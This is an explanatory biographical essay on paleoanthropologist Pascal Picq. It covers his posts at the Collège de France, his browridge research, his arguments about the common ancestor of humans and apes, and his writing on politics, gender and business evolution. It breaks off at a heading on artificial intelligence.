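# Pascal Picq: from research on human origins to writing about artificial intelligence

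## Who is Pascal Picq, and what post did he hold at the Collège de France?

Pascal Picq, born in 1954, is a French paleoanthropologist. Paleoanthropologists study human evolution through fossils, anatomy and comparison with living primates, and Picq's own research was on skulls. He worked at Duke University in North Carolina and then, for at least about fifteen years, at the Collège de France in Paris. He has written about thirty books, mainly for general readers and children.

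From 2017, Picq's books also covered robots, transhumanism (the movement to extend human abilities through technology) and artificial intelligence. He explained why on the page for *Who will take power?* (Odile Jacob, 2017), a book about great apes, politicians and robots. He wrote that stone tools and fire changed the bodies and minds of the first humans some two million years ago, and that new technologies are now doing something similar through the same evolutionary mechanisms, only faster and on a larger scale.

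People also listen to him because publishers print his name next to that of the Collège de France, one of the most prestigious academic institutions in the country. But accounts of what he did there conflict. Some describe him as a professor, some as the holder of a chair, and others as a researcher who never taught.

### From physics to fossils

Picq studied theoretical physics at the University of Paris VI while also taking prehistoric archaeology at Paris I. The biography *Pascal PICQ*, on the French prehistory website Hominidés, lists a maîtrise (then a fourth-year degree) in physics and a licence (a third-year degree) in archaeology. He then moved to vertebrate and human paleontology and wrote his doctoral thesis in that field, again at Paris VI.

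Picq's studies in archaeology were more relevant to his research on human origins than his studies in physics. In *Rapport de l'Atelier « Problématiques actuelles autour des origines et de l'évolution »*, Heyer and Picq assign fossils to paleoanthropology and cultural remains to prehistory, and Picq had studied both fields.

After the thesis he did postdoctoral work at Duke University Medical Center, and stayed on as a research associate and instructor in anatomy. Medical schools have a long history in the study of human fossils. Raymond Dart, who described the first *Australopithecus* in 1925, taught anatomy to medical students in Johannesburg, and Davidson Black, who named Peking Man, did the same in Beijing.

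Picq wanted to know what the parts of a skull are for, such as which features help an animal to chew or survive and which have more to do with winning mates. His work included a series of experiments on the browridge, the bar of bone above the eye sockets. He studied the skulls of hominids, a word he uses for the whole family of humans, their extinct relatives and the great apes. Other specialists define it more narrowly. Brunet (2008), in *Paléontologie humaine*, kept the word for humans and their fossil forerunners, and put chimpanzees and bonobos in a separate sister group.

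Picq's work on natural and sexual selection led him to bring ethology, the study of animal behaviour, into research on human origins, according to the biographical note under his *Archaeology of Migrations* (2017), a colloquium abstract for the French archaeology institute Inrap. For example, bones alone can't show whether large canَines in males are related to rivalry over females. Researchers also have to observe how living monkeys and apes behave.

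Picq tells the story of his career in the 510-page *Itinéraire d'un enfant des Trente Glorieuses* (2023). The Trente Glorieuses are the three decades of French growth after 1945, and Picq aims to tell the history of evolution "on the scale of a lifetime". The chapters begin in the Paris suburbs of Gennevilliers and Argenteuil, move to America in "Lost in translation", and cover his postdoctoral years in "Bones, canines and sex". The last chapter is about his time among companies. In between, he discusses the fossils that changed his field while he was in it: Lucy, the skeleton found in Ethiopia in 1974, when he was twenty, and then the much older Orrorin from Kenya and Toumaï from Chad. The reviewer for Hominidés enjoyed the book but found it crowded, with Picq's private, professional and philosophical lives constantly mixed together. The book is good evidence that Picq sees his career as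 a single story that includes both the laboratory and the boardroom. The Collège's yearbooks are a better guide to who held which post in which year.

### Beside Yves Coppens

The Collège de France dates from the sixteenth century and awards no degrees. Serge Haroche, the physicist who became its administrator in 2012, wrote in its newsletter that its mission is to teach knowledge still in the making. An assembly of the professors elects new professors to chairs, and each professor gives lectures that anyone may attend. When the holder of a chair retires, the chair closes, and the next one may have a different title or belong to another discipline.

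A maître de conférences holds a permanent post below the rank of professor and, at the Collège de France, belongs to the team around a professor's chair. The Collège's yearbook lists the maîtres de conférences under "scientific personnel", after the professors. English-language pages usually translate the title as "lecturer" or "senior lecturer". That fits a French university, where maîtres de conférences do much of the teaching, but it is misleading here because the Collège has no degree students for them to teach.

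Picq took up such a post in 1991, with Yves Coppens, by then a leading figure in the French study of human origins. According to the Collège de France's *Yves Coppens*, he had been on the team that collected Lucy and had directed the Musée de l'Homme, the anthropology museum in Paris, before the Collège elected him in 1983. He held the chair of Paleoanthropology and Prehistory, and about twenty researchers worked in its laboratory.

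Coppens's annual yearbook reports give a fair idea of what his new colleague did. *Paléoanthropologie et préhistoire* (Coppens, 1992) lists Picq as "Maître de Conférences", with the name of the chair in brackets after the title. He sat on a doctoral jury that June. He had published papers on the diet of Lucy's species, on the origins of the human brain and, with the American anatomist William Hylander, on the browridge. On 14 January 1992 he gave a session of Coppens's seminar, on the life of Lucy.

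That session shows what he meant by bringing ethology into the subject. Coppens had opened the seminar a week earlier by arguing from Lucy's pelvis, knee and teeth that she both walked upright and climbed, and ate a broad diet. Picq began with her size, because body size correlates with how much an animal needs to eat, how long it takes to grow up and how long it lives. He then considered where she could find food, water and hiding places, and which predators and competitors lived nearby. From this he tried to infer her social life. Lucy would have lived in an extended family of about twenty, on a range of 30 to 200 square kilometres. At eleven or twelve she would have left for a neighbouring community and attached herself to one male there, while staying on excellent terms with the other females. Relations between groups would have been tolerant. The closest living match was the bonobo,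 and her main competitor was probably a large baboon, *Theropithecus*.

The range and the group size have at least some basis in the body and the habitat, but the friendships have none in the bones and must be inferred from living apes. Picq explains in the 2023 book that related males form the core of chimpanzee groups. Primatologists are therefore familiar with adolescent females moving out, and Lucy's departure looks very much like theirs. A different model ape would give Lucy a different life story. Coppens admired the talk but was careful to write that Picq "attempted" an interpretation.

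The same report helps to explain Picq's later career. Coppens wrote that the laboratory spent a lot of its time on publishing and addressing the public, because demand for lectures, exhibitions, interviews and advice was so large. The laboratory's books for that year include a 78-page paperback by Picq on the life of gorillas and chimpanzees. Within months of his arrival, he was writing for the public alongside his research, in a laboratory that treated such writing as part of the work.

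Thirteen years later, Picq was still at the Collège de France, at the same rank. Coppens gave his closing lecture on 21 June 2005, and devoted his last seminar series to what researchers in the field know they don't know. Picq was the first guest, on 17 May. According to Coppens's (2006) summary in *Paléoanthropologie et préhistoire*, Picq discussed what came before the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, how many lineages there were, and whether the fossil species that specialists have named were really separate or something looser, as with baboons. He then called for a new "evolutionary anthropology" that would take more account of behaviour and the social environment, and in which researchers would stop assuming that every trait is an adaptation. He added that some of the ignorance was deliberate, because there are things people would rather not know, and he thought the attachment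 to a "missing link" was an example.

### Did he teach, and was he a professor?

Herder's *Pascal Picq*, a short publisher's biography, says that he did not teach at the Collège because the assembly had not elected him professor, though he took part in some of the research. This is right about his rank but slightly overstates the lack of teaching. Picq had no lecture course of his own, but he spoke in Coppens's seminar in 1992 and 2005, and on 14 November 2008 he had an hour at a symposium on the teaching of evolution, open to the public as seating allowed. The English version of the site, a machine translation, calls the talk *Man and his evolution* (2008). The French title, given in the programme of the Collège de France's *Enseigner l'Évolution* (2008), is more pointed: "L'homme face à son évolution", or humanity confronted with its evolution.

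Some sources give him a higher rank than he held. PCA-STREAM's contributor profile, *Pascal Picq*, describes him as a professor at the Collège. In 2017 Odile Jacob, who has published many of his books, described him as a lecturer who "holds the paleo-anthropology and pre-history chair". That can't be right, because a lecturer does not hold a chair and this one had closed twelve years earlier.

The error was probably an honest mistake, made when someone changed "in the Chair" to "holds the Chair". The page for Odile Jacob's *Once Upon A Time The Paleoanthropology* (2014) lists him as a senior lecturer "in the Chair" of Palaeoanthropology and Prehistory, which is correct for the Coppens years and close to the wording of the 1992 yearbook.

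The Collège de France's own pages do not list Picq among the professors who held chairs in his field. Coppens held the chair of Paleoanthropology and Prehistory from 1983 to 2005, according to the Collège's announcement of his death. Michel Brunet, the discoverer of Toumaï, succeeded him in a chair with a new title, Human Paleontology, which the Collège de France's *Michel Brunet* dates from 2007 to 2011. Jean-Jacques Hublin followed, first as a visitor from 2014 and then in a newly created chair of Paleoanthropology from 2021, according to the Collège de France's *Jean-Jacques Hublin*. Hublin came from the same laboratory as Picq and had defended his state doctorate under Coppens in December 1991, the year Picq arrived.

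### After 2005

Coppens's retirement left his maîtres de conférences without a chair. In the Collège's yearbook for 2005–06, *Biologie historique et Évolutionnisme* (de Ricqlès, 2007) lists Picq and the paleontologist Martin Pickford among staff attached to Armand de Ricqlès's chair "pour ordre", that is, for administrative purposes. De Ricqlès worked on the fine structure of fossil bone, mostly in animals only distantly related to humans, and he reported Picq's and Pickford's activities separately from those of his team.

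The two lists that follow are very different. Pickford's runs to several pages of new fossils and revised species, much of it in research journals. Picq's has nine articles, nearly all in magazines and reviews for a wider public, among them *Pour la Science*, *Sciences Humaines* and *Le Monde 2*, and seven books or contributions to books, one of which had won a prize from the Académie française. His list is only a selection, so it can't prove that he had stopped doing research. But it leans much further toward writing for the public than the 1992 report, with its long paper in the *American Journal of Physical Anthropology*.

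He did work with de Ricqlès on one cause, defending evolution in schools. The 2008 symposium took place under de Ricqlès's chair. De Ricqlès also coordinated the French version of the US National Academy of Sciences' statement on evolution and creationism, *La Science, l'Évolution et le Créationnisme* (2007), and Picq was one of its eleven translators.

Nobody seems to have published the date Picq left the Collège. The 2005–06 yearbook is the last Collège document found that gives his rank, and the 2008 symposium page names him without one. Brunet's first report, for 2007–08, does not mention him, but that is little evidence that he had left, since he had moved to a different chair.

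Picq left the Collège de France at some point after the 2005–06 academic year, but his biographies don't show exactly when, because they repeat old text. The Inrap note for a November 2015 colloquium still describes him as collaborating there with Professor Coppens, who had retired ten years earlier. The author's note for the 2023 memoir, when Picq was 69, still calls him maître de conférences. Only Cairn.info's *Pascal Picq*, a profile recent enough to mention a 2024 reissue of one of his books, describes him as a former researcher at Duke and the Collège de France, so he had left before it went up.

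## What did he find out about skulls and great apes?

Gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons and many fossil humans have a heavy browridge, while living people have little more than two low swellings above the eyes. Anatomists have argued about the reason since the nineteenth century, partly because no large muscle attaches to the ridge and it has no obvious function. Picq studied the question with William Hylander at Duke, and they published on it from 1989 to 1992.

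There were two main explanations for browridges. In the biomechanical model, the browridge is a brace. Biting and chewing bend the face, and thick bone above the eyes keeps it from bending too far. The Japanese anatomist Banri Endo developed this idea in the 1960s by treating the face as a stiff frame. When an animal bites with its front teeth, the frame carries the force up to the brow, while the jaw muscles at the temples pull down on both sides, so the brow bends like a loaded beam. If browridges exist for this reason, the bone should deform most during biting with the front teeth, and more in animals with long, projecting jaws.

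In the spatial model, which Moss and Young put forward in 1960, the bar is a by-product of the positions of the eyes and the brain. In people, the front of the brain lies more or less on top of the eye sockets, but in a gorilla the sockets are well in front of the brain, and bone has to bridge the gap.

### Measuring a bite

Endo had loaded human and gorilla skulls in the laboratory, and later researchers often cited his results as evidence that biting with the front teeth strongly bends the brow. Picq and Hylander (1989), in *Endo's stress analysis of the primate skull*, reexamined his data and disagreed. The bone between the eyebrows deformed little in either species compared with other parts of the face. Deformation of the brow increased with the total force of the jaw muscles, not necessarily because of front-tooth biting. Picq and Hylander also concluded that engineers' beam formulas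 do not fit the human brow, and that several researchers had drawn conclusions from Endo's work that the data did not support.

To study the face during chewing, Hylander, Johnson and Picq (1991), in *Masticatory‐stress hypotheses and the supraorbital region of primates*, used living crab-eating macaques and olive baboons rather than skulls. They bonded strain gauges to the bone above the eyes and elsewhere on the face, and recorded the signals while the animals bit and chewed. A strain gauge is a small patch whose electrical resistance changes when the surface under it stretches or shortens. Each of theirs had three elements set at different angles, because three readings are just enough to calculate the largest and smallest strain at that spot and their directions.

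The strain above the eyes never exceeded 700 microstrain, even though the animals ate foods of different shapes and textures, according to Picq and Hylander (1992), in *La signification fonctionnelle du torus sus-orbitaire et la transition Homo erectus / Homo sapiens*. One microstrain is a change in length of one part in a million, so at 700 a ten-centimetre strip of bone would lengthen or shorten by 0.07 millimetres. The cheekbone, the bone just below the eye socket and the lower jaw all deformed considerably more. For comparison, the long bones of vertebrates typically reach peaks of 2,000 to 3,000 microstrain in vigorous activity, according to earlier research cited by Pryor (2015) in *Trabecular Bone Structure and Cellular Morphology in the Primate Craniofacial Skeleton*.

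Endo was right that the brow bends in the frontal plane, the plane of the face seen from the front. But it did not bend more when the animals bit with their front teeth than when they chewed, and strain was no higher in animals with longer jaws.

A thick browridge might deform little because it braces the face well, so low strain alone doesn't settle the matter. But the cheekbone withstands much higher strain during the same chewing, which suggests that browridges are far thicker than chewing requires, even with a reasonable margin of safety. Hylander and colleagues concluded that macaques and baboons could lose much of the browridge and still chew safely. They saw "no good reason to believe" that large browridges in any primate, living or fossil, are adaptations to hard chewing. They preferred the spatial model, but added that the bone bridging the gap must also withstand the knocks of an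 active life.

Picq and Hylander thought this mattered to a debate that was still open in the early 1990s, about whether Neanderthals had evolved into modern humans. If chewing builds up the browridge while a child grows, then a change in diet or habits could shrink it, and a Neanderthal population might come to look modern without much genetic change. If the browridge depends instead on an inherited arrangement of brain and face, looking modern would have required more genetic change. Having rejected the chewing model, Picq and Hylander placed Neanderthals on a separate evolutionary branch.

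That step is weaker than the experiment, because genes also change within a single line of descent, so an inherited browridge doesn't prove that there were two lines. Ancient DNA has since provided much better evidence, and it mostly supports the idea of two lines. Neanderthals were a separate population, although they interbred with modern humans. The browridge does seem to be a useful marker of ancestry. White, Soligo and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomic variation in the supraorbital region of catarrhine primates*, mapped 230 points around the eyes and brow on 460 monkeys and apes and 55 fossils. The shape of this region distinguished closely related groups, though less accurately for subspecies than for species. The later human species, including Neanderthals, were at least as distinct from each other as the living primates were.

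### Has the result held?

The finding that chewing barely strains the browridge has held up well. One possible gap was that the 1991 argument did not cover how the browridge grows. Kupczik, Dobson and colleagues (2009), in *Masticatory loading and bone adaptation in the supraorbital torus of developing macaques*, built computer models of three macaque skulls at different stages, from milk teeth to permanent teeth. They used finite element analysis, in which software divides an object into many small blocks and calculates how each deforms under a load. The browridge carried little load at any age, while the cheek arch and the area below the eye carried a lot. They noted that chewing might still shape the browridge if the bone had already adapted by the youngest age they modelled, or if bone there responds to smaller strains than bone elsewhere.

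Ross, Berthaume and colleagues (2011), in *In vivo bone strain and finite-element modeling of the craniofacial haft*, combined new recordings from living animals with a model of a macaque skull and worked out why the brow bends as it does. During chewing, the cheek arches bend downward and twist, pulling on the outer walls of the eye sockets, which bend the brow. Much of the force therefore reaches the brow from the sides rather than up the middle of the face from the front teeth. Chalk, Richmond and colleagues (2011), in *A Finite Element Analysis of Masticatory Stress Hypotheses*, compared four simple ways of loading a skull. Bending in the frontal plane best matched the strains around the eyes, but no single pattern explained the strains as a whole.

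A custom in prehistoric North Africa comes fairly close to repeating the macaque experiment on growing children. More than ten thousand years ago, communities at Afalou Bou Rhummel in Algeria and Taforalt in Morocco removed upper incisors from many of their children. Balzeau and Badawi-Fayad (2005), in *La morphologie externe et interne de la région supra-orbitaire*, studied 42 of their skulls. These people must have bitten differently depending on how many front teeth they had left, yet their browridges looked much the same. Removing the incisors affected only the part of the upper jaw that had held them. One weakness of the comparison is that only four of the skulls definitely had all their incisors. It also provides little evidence about the back teeth, which everyone kept.

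Strain has been measured on a living person's skull once, though not at the brow. Hillam, Goodship and Skerry (2015), in *Peak strain magnitudes and rates in the tibia*, recorded strain on a young man's shin and on his parietal bone, which forms the side and roof of the skull. Strain on the shin passed 2,000 microstrain in the most vigorous exercise, while the highest reading on the skull was only 192, when he headed a heavy exercise ball. So bone can stay thick even when everyday forces hardly strain it, and a browridge that does the same is less odd than it might seem.

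The evidence is mixed. Pryor describes earlier research in which people without teeth had thinner and denser outer bone above the eyes than people with teeth. Chewing therefore seems to affect the bone there in some way, even at low strain, a possibility Kupczik and colleagues had left open. Pryor also scanned the inside of the browridge in humans, chimpanzees, baboons, capuchin monkeys and one gorilla. The inner bone formed dense plates running from front to back, which did not line up with the main strains in computer models of biting chimpanzees. Pryor thought the plates were better explained as protection against blows to the eyes and brain, but did not rule out some role for chewing.

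The spatial model has received less support. Ravosa (1991), in *Interspecific perspective on mechanical and nonmechanical models of primate circumorbital morphology*, found that face size explained more of the variation than any other factor. The distance between brain and eye sockets was correlated with the front-to-back thickness of the browridge in monkeys and apes, but not in prosimians, the group that includes lemurs.

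A bigger problem came in 2018 from Kabwe 1, a fossil skull from Zambia with an enormous browridge. Godinho's team shaved down the browridge on a digital copy. A much smaller one still closed the gap between the sockets and the braincase, and the digital skull deformed in almost the same way during biting. Cosmos' *Eyebrow evolution linked to social signalling* describes the team's social explanation instead. A large browridge might have signalled dominance, and a smooth forehead might have made the eyebrows more expressive. Kabwe 1 is only one skull, and the paleobiologist Markus Bastir urged caution because it has no lower jaw and the team had used a Neanderthal's.

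Picq and Hylander were probably right that chewing doesn't explain large browridges, but their preferred explanation looks incomplete. A social signal would fit Picq's interest in sexual selection, though the strain gauges could not have detected one.

### What did the last common ancestor do?

Picq's other main argument about origins starts from behaviour. He set it out in a 2001 interview with the French radio station RFI, which Hominidés quotes in *Pascal PICQ*. Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos separated from a last common ancestor in Africa six or seven million years ago. (White and colleagues give a range of about six to nine million.) Over the previous thirty years, researchers had observed many supposedly human traits in chimpanzees. Picq listed walking on two legs, tools, hunting, food sharing, sexuality, social systems, laughter, consciousness, empathy and sympathy. He found it more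 plausible that chimpanzees and humans had inherited these traits than that chimpanzees had acquired them all independently. This would mean that apes in the forests of six or seven million years ago already had them all.

This argument relies on parsimony, the principle that biologists prefer the history with fewer changes, other things being equal. Picq's ten traits would need ten origins if they were inherited, but twenty if each had evolved twice.

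This works well for some of the traits, and laughter is probably the best case. Gorillas and orangutans also make panting, laugh-like sounds when tickled, so the behaviour is likely even older than the ancestor Picq had in mind.

But the count of ten against twenty makes the argument look stronger than it is. The traits aren't independent, since animals that hunt together have meat to share. Separate evolution is also less rare than the argument requires. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, capuchin monkeys in Brazil crack nuts with stones, and vampire bats feed blood to hungry companions. None of them inherited these habits from an ancestor they share with us. Chimpanzees and early humans started out with similar hands, brains and groups, so evolving the same habit separately would have been easier for them than for a crow and a human.

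Some of the labels are also too broad. A chimpanzee can walk a few steps upright, but it doesn't have the pelvis or feet of an animal that walks that way all day. Every mammal has some kind of sexuality. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close to us, but they differ a great deal in their sexuality and also differ in who dominates whom. Wild bonobos also use far fewer tools to get food than chimpanzees do, so it isn't clear which species should stand in for the ancestor. Even among chimpanzees, some communities crack nuts with stones and others don't, because the young learn it from their elders. The ancestor may have passed on an ability to learn such things without doing all of them itself.

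In 2009 Tim White, Owen Lovejoy and their colleagues described in detail the fossils of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived in Ethiopia 4.4 million years ago. It had small canines and a grasping big toe, and they argued that it walked upright on the ground. They found no sign in its hands that its ancestors had walked on their knuckles, as chimpanzees and gorillas do. They concluded that the last common ancestor was not much like a chimpanzee and that chimpanzees have changed a great deal since.

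Knuckle-walking is an awkward example for Picq, because the same reasoning applies to it. Chimpanzees and gorillas both do it, so the simplest guess is that their common ancestor, which was also ours, did it too. If White and Lovejoy are right, that guess is wrong and knuckle-walking evolved twice. Their case is still open to dispute. By Picq's dates, *Ardipithecus* lived some two million years after the split, so it is only indirect evidence about the ancestor. In 2021 Thomas Prang and colleagues argued that its hand was quite like a chimpanzee's and suited to hanging from branches.

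This evidence doesn't directly refute Picq, because his list is mostly about behaviour. An ancestor that didn't look like a chimpanzee could still have laughed, shared food and used sticks. But small canines suggest that males fought less than male chimpanzees do, so it is risky to assume the ancestor had the social system of a living ape. Picq said in the same interview that apes have been evolving for as long as we have. His argument is convincing for general abilities such as empathy and simple tool use, but much less so for walking upright or for any particular kind of society. He later used the same comparison with apes when he wrote about politicians and intelligent machines.

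### Against experiments on apes

Picq also campaigns for great apes and supports efforts to end medical experiments on primates, for reasons given in *Pascal PICQ*. He doubts that experiments on captive animals produce reliable results and thinks researchers could use biochemistry, computer models and medical imaging instead. He also argues on moral grounds that an animal "is not a machine" and that great apes suffer and have feelings and empathy, as we do.

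The moral argument doesn't depend on his account of the last common ancestor, because apes would suffer just as much if they had evolved the capacity to suffer separately from us. European law has moved a long way towards his position on apes. A 2010 directive bars experiments on them except in a few emergencies, but still allows research on macaques and other monkeys under certain conditions.

His practical arguments are harder to reconcile with his own research. The browridge experiment used captive monkeys with gauges on their facial bones, and its results have lasted. Captivity probably affects how a skull bends less than it affects behavior or drug responses, so his doubts may be fair in other fields. Researchers now use computer models for part of the work, as he hoped. But Kupczik and colleagues checked theirs against published experimental data, and Ross and colleagues needed new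 recordings from living animals to check their own.

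## How did he go from human origins to advising companies?

Picq began speaking to company managers in the late 1990s, while he was still working under Coppens. According to *Pascal PICQ*, a short biography on a business association's site written in about 2013, he had been giving lectures and seminars to executives for some fifteen years. His subjects widened gradually, and his biggest book on human origins came out after these talks began.

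### A bush rather than a line

That book was *Aux origines de l'humanité* (2001), a two-volume work of about 1,200 pages by many specialists. Picq planned it and directed it with Coppens. The first volume covers the period from the beginning of life to modern humans, and the second is about what, if anything, is unique to humans.

Picq wrote that our lineage is "bushy", as every lineage is at some point in its history. Several species lived at the same time, and most left no descendants, so human evolution was not the familiar single line from an ape to an *Australopithecus* to a human. New fossils tend to complicate the story because a new skull may belong to another extinct branch rather than fill a gap in that line.

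Two reviewers disagreed about how the book handled open questions, such as whether modern humans arose in one part of Africa or separately in several regions. In *Aux origines de l'humanité*, a review for *Pour la Science*, the prehistorian de Beaune (2002) praised Picq and Coppens for treating rival hypotheses fairly. In *D'où venons-nous ?*, the anthropologist Friedberg regretted that they left readers very uncertain and had them compare the chapters for themselves.

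De Beaune also found the volumes repetitive and thought two questions were missing: whether apes raised by people are typical of their species, and whether intelligence tests designed for humans are fair to apes. The second complaint seems a little harsh, because Friedberg quotes one of the contributors, the philosopher Dominique Lestel, wondering what apes in such experiments can tell us except what we expect of them.

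Friedberg liked Picq's conclusion best. In it, Picq argued that researchers should order their comparisons by how closely species are related, and not pile up examples from across the animal kingdom. It's a good rule, though Picq followed it less strictly once he began writing about managers.

### Schools, politicians and women

Picq published *Lucy et l'obscurantisme* in April 2007, a few months after the Turkish creationist Adnan Oktar sent French schools free copies of a lavish *Atlas of Creation*. Picq's book defends evolution against creationism, and Speakers Academy, the agency that sells his lectures, presents it as a plea for secularism. Scientists can use fossils to test claims about the age of humanity, but not to decide whether a religious group should have a say in the biology syllabus. For that Picq needed an argument about the state and its schools, so he was now writing about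 how to run a society as well as about human origins.

Picq then turned to power in *L'homme est-il un grand singe politique ?* (2011), whose title asks whether man is a political ape. Much of his evidence comes from the chimpanzees of Arnhem zoo in the Netherlands, where the primatologist Frans de Waal had studied two males who joined forces and killed a third. Fifteen years later Picq went to film the next generation. Ayo, the second-ranking male, had been challenging Jing, the first, whose half-brother Jelle ranked third. One evening Ayo hung back from going indoors, and the keepers gave him the usual punishment of a night alone in a cage. When they let him out the next morning, the other big males rushed at him and beat him. He survived because a keeper used a fire hose and the females charged. Two weeks later he rejoined the group, heard the males screaming threats from inside the building,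 ran into the canal and drowned.

Picq concluded that the males had planned the attack, and that Ayo had got himself punished on purpose to avoid a night among them. Ayo's motive for dawdling that evening is a guess. The alliance is much easier to establish, because researchers record who grooms whom and who helps whom in fights, so they can see loyalties shift for months before the violence.

Picq compared Nicolas Sarkozy's behaviour towards President Chirac before the 2007 election to the way a challenger gradually stops showing deference. The likeness may not come from shared ancestry, since any two weaker rivals have a reason to team up if together they can beat a stronger one.

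In *Et l'évolution créa la femme* (2020), Picq asked whether men's coercion of women is an evolutionary fate or a cultural invention, and concluded that it is cultural. He told Tournier (2020), of the weekly *La Vie*, that if coercion came with the lineage, closely related species should behave alike, but they don't. When a rhesus macaque attacks a female, the others ignore it, whereas Tonkean macaques step in. Humans and chimpanzees are highly coercive, but bonobos are not. Males stay with their male relatives in all three species, which makes coercion easier but, as bonobos show, not inevitable. Picq also found no link between coercion and how much larger males are than females, although the reviewer for Hominidés finished the book believing there was one.

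This argument counts against the idea that all apes share the same fate. Genes could still play a part in any one species, since rhesus and Tonkean macaques may well differ partly by inheritance. An experiment by de Waal and Denise Johanowicz gives Picq some support. They housed young rhesus macaques with a more easygoing species, and the rhesus learned to reconcile more often after fights. But they did not study sexual coercion in that experiment.

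Picq's account of human history is more speculative. He thinks coercion certainly increased around the time people settled and began to farm, and that a "patriarchal arc" then spread from the Middle East to southern Europe by about 6000 BC. He says the herders who came later from central Eurasia were more egalitarian. The archaeologist Marija Gimbutas argued almost the reverse, that herders from the steppe brought male rule to a peaceful farming Europe. Picq also told Tournier that the violence isn't a matter of economic constraints, although the aggravating factors he listed include growing wealth, settled life and bride price. He probably meant that no type of economy makes the violence unavoidable.

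Anne Gaudron's review of the book for the French Human Rights League, *Et l'évolution créa la femme* (Droits & Libertés, 2021), complained that Picq never says when or how men came to control women. Picq does give some dates in his interview, but Gaudron's complaint that he doesn't explain how is fair. He continued the subject into modern history in *Women, Modernity and Progress* (Odile Jacob, 2022).

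### Darwin in the company

*Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise* came out in 2011, the same year as the book on politics. According to its subtitle, it aims to help companies "adapt and innovate to survive". The fullest discussion of it is *Faut-il suivre Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise ?* by the economist Le Bas (2017), who admired Picq's book but disagreed with much of it.

Picq starts from three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, their numbers must vary, and resources must be limited. He thinks companies meet all three. In evolution, variations first arise without any plan, some useful and some harmful, and selection then keeps some of them. As he had put it in 2001, the environment only selects variations and does not create them.

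In Picq's account of business, the inventor supplies the variations and the entrepreneur picks out the ones worth developing. He takes this idea from Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who distinguished inventing something from bringing it to market. Le Bas thought Schumpeter deserved better treatment, but forgave Picq for confusing the economist John Maynard Keynes with the biologist John Maynard Smith.

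Picq then distinguishes two kinds of innovation, one of which he names after Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought, before Darwin, that living things change in response to their surroundings. Lamarckian innovation meets a known demand, as when engineers in an established industry improve a product they already make. Picq's example is Airbus. In Darwinian innovation, researchers try things without asking whether they will be useful, and accept wasted time and surprises. A company needs both, but Picq thinks France is too attached to the Lamarckian kind because of its engineering schools and its reluctance to take risks.

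His most concrete business example is the car industry. Biologists once sorted species by two strategies, called r and K. An r species, such as the mouse, has many young and puts little effort into each, while a K species, such as the elephant, has few and puts a lot of effort into each. Picq classes German luxury carmakers as K companies, and Fiat and the Renault of the past as r companies. He argues that r companies go through brutal rounds of selection while K companies last longer, and that a company can't easily switch strategies.

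The biology doesn't support the lesson, though the comparison describes the two business models neatly. Slow breeding is dangerous when conditions change quickly. Every species of great ape is endangered, as Picq knows from campaigning for them, while rats and mice are thriving. Car companies are also more flexible than species, because they can follow both strategies at once. Toyota sold ordinary cars for decades before it launched Lexus, and Volkswagen owns both Škoda and Porsche.

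### Does the comparison hold?

Picq himself warned that analogies between companies and biology are often too loose, and noted that a company has no offspring to count. Yet he also wrote that companies "are like species" and are subject to the mechanisms of evolution.

The main difficulty is that mutations are random and most innovation is not. Companies employ people to solve particular problems, remember what worked, and copy their competitors. Animals can't choose to copy another species' traits. Le Bas thinks business innovation is basically Lamarckian because companies learn.

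Evolutionary economists had worked on this problem long before Picq. La Vie des idées (2010) traces their field back to Thorstein Veblen, and its modern form to Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson in the 1970s. Their best reply, which Le Bas takes from Stan Metcalfe and Mark Boden, is that selection can matter even when variation isn't random, as long as it is "blind", meaning that nobody knows in advance which new idea will win. For example, a drug company chooses its candidates carefully, but most still fail.

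Le Bas answers that companies become less blind as they learn. Metcalfe responded by looking for selection inside the company as well. Managers test several options, drop most and launch a few, which then succeed or fail in the market.

This version also solves a problem with Picq's subtitle. Natural selection adapts a population through the deaths of many of its members, which doesn't help the head of one company. But if projects are what vary, the company can survive by letting most of them fail. Picq's entrepreneur, who chooses among inventions, already fits this version quite well.

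Almost any success will fit either Darwinian or Lamarckian innovation, so Picq's scheme can't predict much. The advice to give researchers some freedom may be sound, but the evidence for it has to come from companies. Picq himself called Darwin and Lamarck a "very heuristic" system of thought, meaning one that helps people find ideas, and the book does that. Le Bas suspected that executives listen to Picq because he talks so differently about a problem they already know.

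### Lectures, prizes and digital platforms

The simplification goes further in his lectures. *Relevant management* (2022), Télécom Paris Alumni's announcement of an evening near Aix-en-Provence, lists two main types of social organisation in evolution and management, macaques and chimpanzees, followed by the question "So, macaque or chimpanzee?" Presumably the choice is between fixed ranks and shifting alliances. But in a book two years earlier, Picq had used macaques to show how much related species can differ and had placed chimpanzees among the most violent primates, which may make both poor models for a manager.

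The business association's biography, *Pascal PICQ*, describes Picq as an expert for APM, a French association for company managers, and an associate member of the Médicis committee and the Academy of Entrepreneurs. It also records a 2009 prize from the Cercle des Entrepreneurs du Futur for the "impertinent company", and his 2010 text arguing that such a company is able to evolve. This gives some support to his agency's claims, but his activities outside research are hard to check because the biography is also promotional and he may have supplied it himself.

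Speakers Academy also credits Picq with columns in the newspapers *Les Echos* and *Sud Ouest*, a social innovation prize from the Malakoff-Médéric foundation, and membership of three bodies concerned with the digital economy. One is an observatory of "uberisation", the takeover of a trade by platforms that connect customers with people offering a service. myRHline's *Lancement d'un observatoire de l'Uberisation* reports that Grégoire Leclercq and Denis Jacquet founded the observatory to make proposals on the social and tax problems this causes. But the agency seems to be the only source for Picq's membership, as well as for the columns, the prize and his place in a movement of "new economy" companies.

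There is better evidence of Picq's involvement in the Institute for Digital Sovereignty, which is concerned with how far France and Europe control the technology they depend on. UP' Magazine lists him as a member of the institute's scientific council and a contributor to the first issue of its papers, in about 2015. The issue covered the power of the internet giants, the protection of European companies and jobs, and the "black boxes" that the French intelligence services used to analyse people's data.

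By then digital technology was a natural subject for him, because the executives who came to hear him were worried about platforms and he already had a theory about adapting to change. In the 2011 book he had used co-evolution, in which a change in one species alters the selection acting on others, to explain how living communities develop. According to Speakers Academy, he later extended it to techniques that societies invent and then have to adapt to. A taxi-booking platform fits this well, since a few entrepreneurs build it and then drivers, passengers and lawmakers all have to change what they do.

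## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence, and what does he argue?

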